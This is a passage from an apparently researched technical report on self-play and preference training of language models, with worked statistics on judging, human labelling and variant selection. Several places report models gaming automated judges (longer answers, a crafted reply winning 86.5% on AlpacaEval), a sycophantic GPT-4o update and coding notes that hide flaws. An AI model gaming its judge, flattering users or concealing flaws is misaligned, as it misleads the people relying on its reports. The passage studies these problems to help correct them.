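SPPO sets a target for each answer's probability. An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability, and with η = 1, one that wins 70% should become e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, trains on a preferred and a rejected answer without a separate reward model. It only widens the gap between the two, which it can do by making the rejected answer less likely without making the preferred one more likely.

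Wu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds, using about 20,000 fresh prompts in each. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The Mistral model's win rate, corrected for length, rose from 17.1% to 28.5%, with gains of 7.7 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 1.6 in the third. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 22.9% to 38.8%. The Mistral model's average on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness rose by only about one point over the first two rounds and then fell slightly, so the training mostly made a judge more likely to choose the model's answers.

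### Playing against the previous version

In SPIN, a model competes against its predecessor, and human-written answers serve as the target. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model that has already trained on a set of prompts and reference answers. The old model writes its own answer, y′, to each prompt. The new model then trains to tell the reference answer, y, from y′ by minimizing

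log(1 + exp(−λ × [log(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) − log(p_new(y′) / p_old(y′))]))

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the two models give an answer, and λ controls how far the new model moves. The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69, because the two models are identical. It falls as the new model makes the reference answer more likely relative to the old model's answer. The new model then writes the answers for the next round.

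SPIN needs no judge because it always treats the reference answer as the winner. This also limits what training can achieve, because the model stops improving once its answers have the same distribution as the references. If people wrote frank notes for the coding programs, SPIN would push the model towards their level of frankness but no further. It would also push the model away from any note of its own that was franker than the reference.

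The average score of Chen and colleagues' model on six tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with smaller gains each time. Its TruthfulQA score rose by more than five points in the first round. In one example, the original model invented exact percentages for how people in Southampton commute, but after one round it said that it lacked current data. However, the reference answers in these experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI models, so the model was learning to imitate another model rather than people.

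The frank and evasive versions of a coding note may differ in only one sentence. *DRIFT* (Liao, Song and Lu, 2026) adapts SPIN to cases like this. The method finds the longest sequence of words that the model's output and the reference share in the same order, then removes it from the comparison so that training concentrates on the rest. It improved dialogue summaries by up to 16%. A natural next test would be to apply it to disclosures of flaws.

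### Keeping the model near its starting point

SPPO limits how far the model moves in each round, but nothing keeps it near the original model, so small moves can add up. The judge may also be less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran SPPO for nine rounds. Performance peaked in the third round and then declined, which they suspect was due to overoptimization.

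Their remedy, regularized self-play, adds a penalty λR to SPPO's loss, where R measures the distance from the original model and λ sets its weight. Combining two forms of KL divergence gave the best results with the Mistral model. *Reverse* KL, the usual form in RLHF, penalizes the model for giving answers that the original would rarely give. *Forward* KL penalizes it for dropping answers that the original often gave. Under suitable conditions, the latest model converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, so developers don't need to average over rounds.

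These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the same Mistral model, which started at 17.1% with answers averaging 1,676 characters. IPO is similar to DPO but does not assume Bradley–Terry scores.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |
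| RSPO | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% | 2,286 |

The penalty slowed the first round slightly but helped in the later ones. RSPO's answers also became more varied from round to round, which would give the next pool more spread, while SPPO's became slightly more alike. But a penalty on distance from the original model preserves bad habits as well as good ones. If the original coding model discloses a flaw in 20% of its notes, the penalty makes it harder to raise that rate to 80%, even when the judge is right to favor the increase.

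Later work has tested how much of the improvement comes from self-play. Direct Nash Optimization, another 2024 method, adds a stronger model's answer to the samples for each prompt. An annotator model scores them all, and the model trains on pairs whose scores differ widely. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the method and raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% in three rounds. Three changes each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points: leaving out the stronger model's answers, leaving out pairs from earlier rounds, and using only pairs that the stronger model won. Varying the number of the model's own samples from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points. Each result comes from a single run, but the pattern suggests that outside answers contributed more than extra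 self-comparisons. The version that used only the stronger model's wins resembles SPIN, in which the reference answer always wins, and its lower score is evidence that a model benefits when its own answers can win.

Tsai and colleagues also note that the practical method loses the theory's guarantees because it uses limited samples, a judge's scores and a single final model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the preference game to image generators and describes a version for more than two players. That version fits a pool of eight variants better than a series of two-player games does, but nobody appears to have used it to select for a value.

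### Choosing the tasks

A comparison can reveal a difference between variants only if the task brings it out. SPPO and RSPO used fixed prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 prompts. Fixed prompts make rounds comparable, but the model may learn to do well only on those prompts, and many stop revealing differences once every variant handles them equally well.

Alternatively, the model can make its own prompts. *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called eva as a game between a creator of prompts and a solver. The solver writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The creator favours prompts with a large gap between the best and worst scores and rewrites them, for example by adding constraints. The solver then trains on answers to the new prompts. Prompts that are too easy or too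 hard produce answers with similar scores, so the creator tends to skip them.

After ordinary DPO training, one more round with eva raised a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, from 51.6% to 60.1%. A round with new prompts, mostly written by people, reached 59.8%. The result depended on which prompts eva rewrote. Choosing them at random gave 57.5%, and favouring those with the smallest gaps in reward scores gave 52.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, eva made almost no difference to the length-corrected win rate. Its benefits grew with the quality of the reward model. This would matter for values, because eva favours tasks with a wide spread in reward scores. If those scores mostly reflected polish, it would favour tasks on which notes differ in polish.

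*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without outside prompts. The same model plays two roles. With a special instruction, it is a Challenger that writes queries, and without the instruction, it is a Solver that answers them. The Solver gets a higher reward for answers that a reward model scores above the Solver's average for that query. The Challenger gets a higher reward for queries on which the Solver's average is low. If the Solver averages 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three queries, the overall average is 0.6, and the Challenger's rewards relative to it are −0.3, 0 and +0.3.

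In some runs, this contest degenerated. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most queries in Python, even when code was clearly no help. Kuba and colleagues added a second score to both roles' rewards, which let them continue training more or less indefinitely. A copy of the original model produces this score by rating each exchange on seven criteria, such as a clear instruction and a useful answer. The finished model beat the original in 40.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons, about the same as the 40.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on existing prompts. Because ties count separately, the original would win a third of the time against itself.

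As training went on, the Challenger made harder requests. One asked for instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank of air. Requests like this could be good tests of candour, because the honest response is to say the plan won't work. They would select for candour only if the judge preferred that response to a confident set of instructions.

None of these experiments used tasks meant to bring out values. On an ordinary request, a frank model and an evasive one may give the same answer, so to compare candour, developers need tasks in which being candid has a disadvantage. Such tasks are feasible, since OpenAI's tests of confessions deliberately provoked misbehaviour. In a dilemma, a user might ask for a short, upbeat summary of a program to send to a client when the program has a serious security flaw. Some of the programs should have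 no serious flaw, or a variant could win by confessing to everything. In a long task, a coding agent might delete the wrong file early on and write its report hours later. Long tasks are more expensive to run and judge, but they can expose a variant that admits small errors but not large ones.

### Biases in the judge's choices

Model judges have well-known biases, and self-play gives the variants many chances to exploit them. Some judges favour the first answer they read, and others favour the second. This breaks the game's basic assumption that the two probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a judge picks A 65% of the time when A comes first and 45% of the time when A comes second. The usual correction is to ask once in each order and average the results, which gives 55% here. Some developers count a pair as a tie if the judge changes its choice. Either method doubles the number of judgments.

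Many judges also favour long answers. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited this bias in PairRM, because IPO's answers grew by about two-thirds in three rounds and PairRM preferred them to SPPO's in the last round, while GPT-4 Turbo did not. A length-corrected win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Developers can also compare only outputs of similar length, or give every variant a word limit. Correcting for length needs care when judging candour, because a note that admits three flaws is naturally longer than one that admits none. A judge that favours length may reward variants for inventing flaws, but a strict length penalty may reward them for leaving out real ones. Developers can check for both problems by planting known flaws in the programs.

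Correcting for length does not make a judge hard to fool. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program that gave the same specially crafted reply to every instruction reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

Judges also tend to favour their own outputs and those of related models. In research that Tsai and colleagues cite, judges gave models trained on the judge's own outputs an average advantage of about 24%, and models trained on outputs from the same family as the judge an average advantage of 3% to 9%. GPT-4o both produced the training outputs and acted as judge in Tsai and colleagues' main experiments, so this bias may explain part of the improvement they report. In self-play, all the variants may be related to the judge, and the bias could then favour those that have changed least. This would slow progress towards candour if candour requires a large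 change. Developers can reduce the problem by using a judge from another family, or several judges, and by checking a sample of the choices against human labels.

A *self-rewarding model* judges its own variants. In work by Yuan and colleagues from 2024, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged its own answers and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO, and the updated model wrote and judged the answers in the next round. Wu and colleagues report that its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, not corrected for length, rose from 9.9% after the first round to 20.4% after the third. The average length of its answers also more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, so some of the improvement may be due to longer answers being favored. If such a model writes an evasive note, it may well also rate that note as acceptable. A separate judge avoids this, although it can become outdated as the variants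 change.

### More comparisons, but no new information about people

When a judge rather than the rules of a game decides the winner, each new comparison shows only what the judge prefers. Five answers to a prompt form ten pairs, so SPPO's 60,000 prompts allowed about 600,000 comparisons without any new human labels. PairRM, the judge, had learned about people's preferences only from labels collected before the first round.

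More comparisons reduce errors due to chance, but if the judge is wrong on average, they also make the wrong result more certain. Suppose people prefer the frank note 60% of the time, and the judge prefers the evasive one 55% of the time. After 100 comparisons by the judge, the frank note still has about a 13% chance of being ahead. After 10,000, it has almost none.

Self-play can still make better use of what the judge has learned from people. It finds answers that the judge rates highly but the model would rarely have given, and makes them common. New information about what people value has to come from outside the loop, through human labels or human-written reference answers.

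## Choosing which comparisons people make, and how many

Because human labels are expensive, developers have to decide how many to collect in a batch and which outputs people should compare. The number depends mostly on how close the variants are.

### How many comparisons separate two variants

Suppose people compare n pairs of notes, one from coding variant A and one from variant B in each pair. If the variants are equally good, A's share of wins will average 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. A two-sided 5% test reports a difference when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. Developers usually also want 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference in 80% of batches. For that, the true win rate p must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Solving for n gives

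n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

At a true win rate of 60%, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 190.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Detecting an advantage half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. AlphaGo Zero could look for a 55% win rate because its games needed no people. If a person takes two minutes to compare two coding notes, 780 comparisons take 26 hours.

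If all eight variants in a pool are equally good, testing each of the 28 pairs at the 5% level will produce an average of 1.4 false positives. Dividing the 5% by 28 keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate from 780 to about 1,570 per pair. Few developers would pay for the resulting total of about 44,000 comparisons in every batch.

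### Ties, disagreement and prompts

These figures assume that every comparison has a winner and that the labels are independent. But people often see no difference. Suppose 30% of pairs are ties and A wins 60% of the others. If people have to choose and pick at random when they see no difference, A's win rate falls to 57% and the test needs about 400 comparisons. If they can declare a tie, about 280 comparisons will provide the 190 decisive ones needed. Developers should still report the ties, since winning 60% of decisive comparisons means little if 90% of pairs are tied.

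*RouteJudge* (2026) describes a voting interface that doesn't force people to choose when both answers are unsatisfactory. This is useful for judging candour, because if both answers hide the same flaw, a forced choice rewards one of them for hiding it.

Raters also differ in what they prefer and how careful they are, and *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (2026) identifies these differences as a source of both noise and systematic bias. Careless mistakes make differences between variants harder to detect. If a fifth of labels are wrong at random, a true win rate of 60% looks like 56%, and the test needs about 540 comparisons instead of 190. More labels can make up for random mistakes, but they don't resolve real disagreement. A 55% win rate could mean that 75% of programmers and 35% of managers prefer A's notes, in which case developers have to decide whose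 preference counts.

Several labels from one person also carry less information than the same number from different people. If 39 raters give 20 labels each, and any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the 780 labels carry as much information as 780 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 270, independent ones. The same applies to many labels on one prompt.

The prompts have to represent the model's actual work. Suppose variant A wins 55% of comparisons against variant B on small scripts and 30% on security software. If scripts make up 90% of real use and security software the rest, A's overall win rate is 52.5%. On a test set split evenly between the two, it would be 42.5%, and B would look better. Developers who care about candour may still want extra security tasks, because hiding a flaw does more harm there. They can then weight the results back to the real proportions or report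 the two win rates separately.

### The best of many looks too good

Choosing the highest scorer from a large pool also favours variants that were lucky in the test. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each one's rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer looks about 20 points better than it is. On the scale used for chess ratings, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a 20-point lead implies a win rate of 53%, even though the variants are evenly matched. With eight variants, the bias is about 14 points.

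An error of 10 points is already quite small, since reaching it takes about 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents of known strength. With 300 votes, the error and the bias would both double.

Choosing the top scorer is still sensible if the variants really differ. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the measurement error. The top scorer of 27 will then look about 28 points better than average, and on average half of that lead will disappear when people test the variant again. If the variants' true ratings barely differ, nearly all of the lead will disappear.

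### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers have used human votes to select among variants on a large scale at Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. In a sample of comparisons from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks, and Google had 10 on the main site. Developers could see each variant's score and publish only the best.

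Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of this choice. They report in one passage that testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. These figures imply very different standard deviations among the variants' scores, roughly 65 and 27 points.

They also ran a test on the site itself. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked the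 two versions.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By its own estimate, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrank towards zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the identical copies' intervals overlapped, and that any developer could test private variants under a policy published in March 2024.

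The operators' estimate is plausible for variants of similar quality. If each of 50 equal variants received 3,000 votes, the calculation in the previous section would give a bias of about 14 points. But even 14 points can change a model's rank when several models are within 17 points of each other. The operators also argued, in a statement reported by The Decoder, that private testing helps developers find the version people prefer. This is true to the extent that a version's lead reflects people's preferences rather than chance.

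The chosen variant also has to be the one that users receive. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena as saying that Meta should have made clear that the Llama 4 model on the Arena's leaderboard was an experimental version customized for human preference. The Arena then added the public release to its site for separate testing.

### Measuring the winner again

The remedy for selection bias is to choose a winner with one set of labels and score it with another. The new labels were not used to make the choice, so luck is as likely to lower the second score as to raise it. Using new prompts and, if possible, new raters also shows whether the first result depended on a particular set of tasks or people.

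The second estimate should exclude the old labels. If a variant's first 1,000 votes overstate its rating by 20 points, pooling them with 1,000 new votes still leaves an error of about 10. In 2025, the Arena's operators promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, they would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the Arena's policy as of April 2026, still allows developers to test several variants privately. Under this policy, the Arena marks the score of any model first tested in private as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release.

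Testing in two stages also saves labels. Suppose one of eight coding variants would beat the current model 60% of the time and the other seven would only match it. If each variant is compared with the current model 100 times, the best one scores highest about 70% of the time. Another 190 fresh labels then test the leader, and if it fails, the developers can keep the current model. The two stages take 990 labels in total. Testing all eight variants with 190 labels each would take 1,520 and still leave the winner's score biased upwards.

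Fresh labels correct for results that were due to luck, but not for cases where people really do prefer the wrong thing, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

### Uncertain pairs

Developers can also reduce the number of labels they need by choosing which pairs people see, a method called *active learning*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one label gives about a difference in scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first output wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair in which one output wins 90% of the time, so a label on the even pair gives nearly three times as much information.

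Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how many labels a reward model needs to predict the preferred answer in every pair. Many earlier methods pick the pair whose score difference has the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun's simpler method subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the half-width of the interval and picks the pair with the largest result. Suppose the estimated differences for two pairs are 2.0 ± 1.5 and 0.2 ± 0.6. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the preferred answer is already clear. The method gives the first pair −0.5 and the second 0.4, so people label the second.

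The new rule can need far fewer labels when only a few pairs are close. In one of the paper's examples, all but one of d unrelated pairs have a score difference of 1, and the remaining pair has a small difference ε. Choosing by width alone needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps returning to pairs whose winners are already clear. The new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

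Zhao and Jun also prove a limit on how far any such method can go. For a more elaborate algorithm, the main term in the number of labels is

ρ* = min over allocations of the maximum over pairs of (variance of the estimated difference / squared true difference)

An allocation divides the labels among the pairs, and the variance is that of a single label. Any method that is reliable on every problem of this kind needs at least a constant times ρ* labels. The constant becomes less favourable when some pairs are very one-sided, and the algorithm's full bound has further terms. Close pairs need so many labels because the difference is squared in the denominator, as in the table of sample sizes.

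In tests on Anthropic's public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, the simpler rule predicted held-out choices better than five other methods, including choosing comparisons at random. These experiments trained only a small scoring layer on top of a frozen two-billion-parameter model. The rule also serves a different purpose from choosing the best variant. Developers don't need to know which of the two worst variants is better, even if they are almost tied, so they should reserve close comparisons for the leaders.

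### Large gaps and random pairs

The most informative pair for a reward model may be a poor one for training the model that writes the answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 30 open models and tested several rules for choosing two answers per prompt. A group of small reward networks predicted each answer's score, and their disagreement measured how uncertain the predictions were. A large language model then labelled the chosen pairs in place of people. The table shows how much training on these labels improved scores over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1, first for an eight-billion-parameter model and then for a reward model.

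| Pair chosen for each prompt | Trained model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

With the large-gap rule, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs produced better models than 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues think the model learns more from clear contrasts than from close calls between two good answers. Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse trained model than choosing at random, and its small advantage for the reward model was within the experiment's noise.

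The gain may depend on having very different models in the pool. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an active method with all the answers drawn from the model in training, as in an answer-level pool. The method chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large predicted gap. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs across models of up to seven billion parameters and several automatic judges, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some severe losses of general ability in one small model.

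Evidence from real human labels is scarcer and less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports good results for active selection on many control tasks with simulated labels. With crowdsourced human labels, however, none of the methods predicted preferences well, and none did better with active than with random selection. Random selection is therefore a reasonable default for a first batch, and developers should test any more complex rule against it.

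### Varied pairs

Many answers from one model are near-copies, and labels on near-copies are mostly wasted. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in choosing which answers to train on. The model writes many answers to a prompt, a fixed reward model scores them all, and training makes the best one more likely and a few others less likely. The simplest of AMPO's three methods for picking those others takes the lowest scorers. Another groups answers by meaning and takes the lowest scorer in each group.

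The third, Opt-Select, looks for a set S of rejected answers that lies close to as many bad answers as possible. It minimizes

Σ wᵢ × (distance from answer i to the nearest answer in S), with wᵢ = exp(average score − score of i)

If the average score is 0.5, an answer scoring 0.1 has a weight of 1.49 and one scoring 0.9 has 0.67, so low-scoring answers count for more. The method assumes that making one answer less likely also makes similar answers less likely.

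Suppose five of eight coding notes say that everything works, one blames the user, one invents a flaw and one is frank. The three lowest-scoring notes could all say that everything works, while grouping would also select the note that blames the user and the one that invents a flaw. AMPO doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, because the reward model scores every answer. Developers could reduce it by grouping the notes first and showing people one from each group, but this use is untested.

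### Sending the doubtful cases to people

People can also leave the easy comparisons to a judge. In the simplest form of this *routing*, developers compare the judge's choices with human labels on a sample, find the level of confidence above which the two usually agree, and send comparisons below that level to people. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites a related method from 2025 that passes cases on according to the judge's confidence and aims to guarantee a certain rate of agreement with people. It also warns that judges with different names or prompts can be close to copies of one another. Such judges may all make the same mistake, so disagreement within a panel is an unreliable way to detect errors.

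Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for likely errors in another way. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The program then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels. It keeps the labels at the top and reverses those at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagrees. People label pairs ranked just above the reversed ones. A new reward model then trains on the trusted labels and four copies of each human label, and the process repeats.

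With human labels for 6% of a collection of dialogues, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs reached 89.6%, against 74.7% for GPT-4o's choices. Each of these human labels raised accuracy about 16 times as much as a randomly placed one. A language model trained on the result beat a baseline 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained on all the human labels and 49.2% for one trained only on GPT-4o's labels. The collection has 161,000 training pairs, so 6% is still nearly 10,000 labels.

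These results probably overstate how well the method would work with people. Xu and colleagues took the "human" answers from existing labels. They first trained a reward model on all the labels, then reversed the 25% that conflicted with its predictions. This may have corrected many mistakes, but it also made the answers easier for a reward model to predict. Some of the reversed labels could have been unusual but sincere preferences, which are just what developers would want people to contribute.

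Human labels can also guide the judge directly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI labellers see up to eight already labelled comparisons before they label a new one.

Combining human and AI labels carries a further risk when a program picks the pairs. Suppose a judge favours longer notes by 10 percentage points. This bias cancels out of the estimated value of frankness if the franker note is longer in half of ordinary pairs. But if the program chooses pairs in which the franker note is longer 80% of the time, the judge overstates people's preference for frankness by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 percentage points.

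*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates human preferences and an LLM judge's bias together. Its method favours comparisons that would still be informative about human preferences after allowing for the bias. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, it reduced a measure of the loss from imperfect labels by 29.1% relative to a similar method that ignored the bias when choosing pairs. The advantage can disappear if the developers' model of the bias is poor.

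### Errors in the cases people never see

If people label only the pairs the judge is unsure about, they miss the ones it gets wrong with confidence. Suppose a judge is unsure about 100 of 1,000 pairs and gets 40 of them wrong. It is confident about the other 900 and gets 90 wrong. Labeling only the 100 would correct 40 errors and leave 90. Those 90 may also share a feature, such as a polished note that hides a flaw, and training would then push the model to produce more of it.

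*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from reasoning problems. When models trained on their own most common answers, they improved at first and then got much worse, as wrong answers became more common and training reinforced them. Correct labels for a limited share of problems did not prevent this decline when the researchers chose the problems at random or by how the model's answers were distributed. The labels did prevent it when the researchers chose the problems where a correction would change the training signal most. Identifying those problems requires knowing the right answers in advance, so the researchers trained two small classifiers on the labels collected so far to predict where the model was wrong and which corrections would help most. With correct labels for 20% of problems, this method did better than training without any correct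 labels.

Developers could likewise train a model on the cases where people overruled the judge. But that model could learn about the judge's confident errors only if people sometimes reviewed cases where the judge was confident. Xu and colleagues include a small check like this, asking people about fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from those that looked easiest. The check would catch a judge that had badly misunderstood the task, but could easily miss a rare type of error. If 2% of confident choices are wrong, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors 36% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 150 labels.

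Showing people only hard cases also distorts the comparison between variants. One coding variant might beat another in 60% of all pairs but only 50% of the hard ones, and people who saw only the hard pairs would conclude that the variants were equal.

Both problems are smaller if every pair has some chance of reaching a person. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a rule that randomly selects comparisons for people to label, favouring informative and inexpensive ones but giving every pair a minimum probability of selection. In the example with 1,000 pairs, people could label all 100 doubtful pairs and a random 5% of the confident ones, which adds 45. Each of those 45 represents 20 pairs, so four or five errors among them would suggest 80 to 100 errors in the confident group. The margin of error would be about 9 percentage points on an error rate of 10%, which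 is too wide to measure the judge precisely but narrow enough to detect a judge that is wrong on a third of its confident pairs.

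## Keeping the preferred variants and what this does to the model's values

After people or a judge have chosen the winners, developers build the next model from them. The methods for doing this differ in how much of the winners' behaviour they pass on. Repeated selection also makes the model's answers more alike, which eventually stops its values from changing.

### Ways to retain a winner

The most direct way to keep a preferred variant is to adopt its weights. If one of the eight coding variants wins, developers copy its weights or adapter and discard the other seven. This takes no training, and the next model admits flaws as often as the winner did, but it also inherits all the winner's other habits, including those nobody compared. Any variation in the next round then has to come from new variants.

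Developers can instead fine-tune the current model on the winning answers, which makes it more likely to produce their wording. This suits answer-level pools, which have no winning weights to copy, but it doesn't use the losing answers. Training on winner–loser pairs, for example with DPO, uses both, but the model learns only from the differences between them. If both answers admit the flaw and the winner is tidier, the model learns to be tidy.

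*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these two kinds of training change a model's values. The researchers asked models 550 questions on contested topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a machine-written set of instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

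Training on pairs from UltraFeedback generally changed the models less, and the amount depended on the algorithm. On climate change, supportive answers rose by 1 point with DPO, by 20 with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and by 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the preferred and rejected answers expressing nearly the same values. Training on pairs they built from answers with clearly different values could reshape the model. Developers who want to train candour from pairs therefore need pairs in which one note admits a flaw and the other hides it.

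Pairs can also move values in an unwanted direction. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct rose during fine-tuning on answers and fell during DPO. They predicted the changes during DPO from the pairs alone, before any training, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the project, calls the prediction results somewhat inconclusive across all the models and datasets it covers. It also reports that 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions to the whole, so a check of this kind before each update would take little compute.

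### Retraining on the picks

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when developers repeatedly fine-tune a model on the answers that people pick, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating case was image generators such as Midjourney, which shows users four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and the enlarged pictures end up in datasets that can train later generators.

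In the mathematical version, the model produces K answers and a person picks one. The probability of picking answer k is

e^(r_k) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_K))

where r is the reward, or how much people like an answer. With two answers this is the Bradley–Terry model. The developers then retrain the model until it gives each answer as often as people picked it. When K is very large, the sum in the denominator is close to K times the model's average, and the update becomes

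p_new(x) = p_old(x) × e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r under p_old)

Each round therefore multiplies an answer's probability by e to the power of its reward, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose the coding model admits flaws in 20% of its notes, and a note that does so has a reward advantage of 1. The odds of an admission start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and each round multiplies them by e, or about 2.72. After one round they are 0.68, which is a share of 40%. Smaller pools give slower progress:

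| Notes per pick | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 27% | 37% | 47% | 59% |
| 8 | 20% | 37% | 58% | 77% | 89% |
| Very many | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% | 93% |

With two notes per pick, the share after one round is the chance that both notes are frank (4%) plus the chance that only one is (32%) times the 73% chance that it wins, which gives 27%. A small K slows the change because no answer can become more than K times as likely in one round. Eight notes already come close to the limit here because the reward advantage is modest, but larger pools are needed when rewards differ more. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation with larger rewards and found that pools of 256 or more behaved almost identically, while pools of 16 or 32 improved more slowly.

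These figures also assume that people often pick the worse note, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts when rewards are close. If people always picked a frank note when the pool contained one, pools of eight would raise the share of frank notes from 20% to 83% in one round.

### Why many rounds act like a weak penalty

After t rounds with very large pools, the model has multiplied each answer's original probability by e^(r) a total of t times. Its distribution is therefore proportional to

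p_0(x) × e^(t × r(x))

The exact solution to RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β is proportional to p_0(x) × e^(r(x)/β). This matches the result of t rounds of picking and retraining when β = 1/t. Four rounds thus give the same model as RLHF with a penalty weight of 0.25, but require no reward model or penalty calculation.

In the example, the KL divergence from the original model is about 1.27 at a 93% share of admissions, so the average reward minus the penalty is 0.93 − 0.25 × 1.27, or about 0.615. Stopping at 83% would give 0.60 and going on to 99% would give 0.605, both lower.

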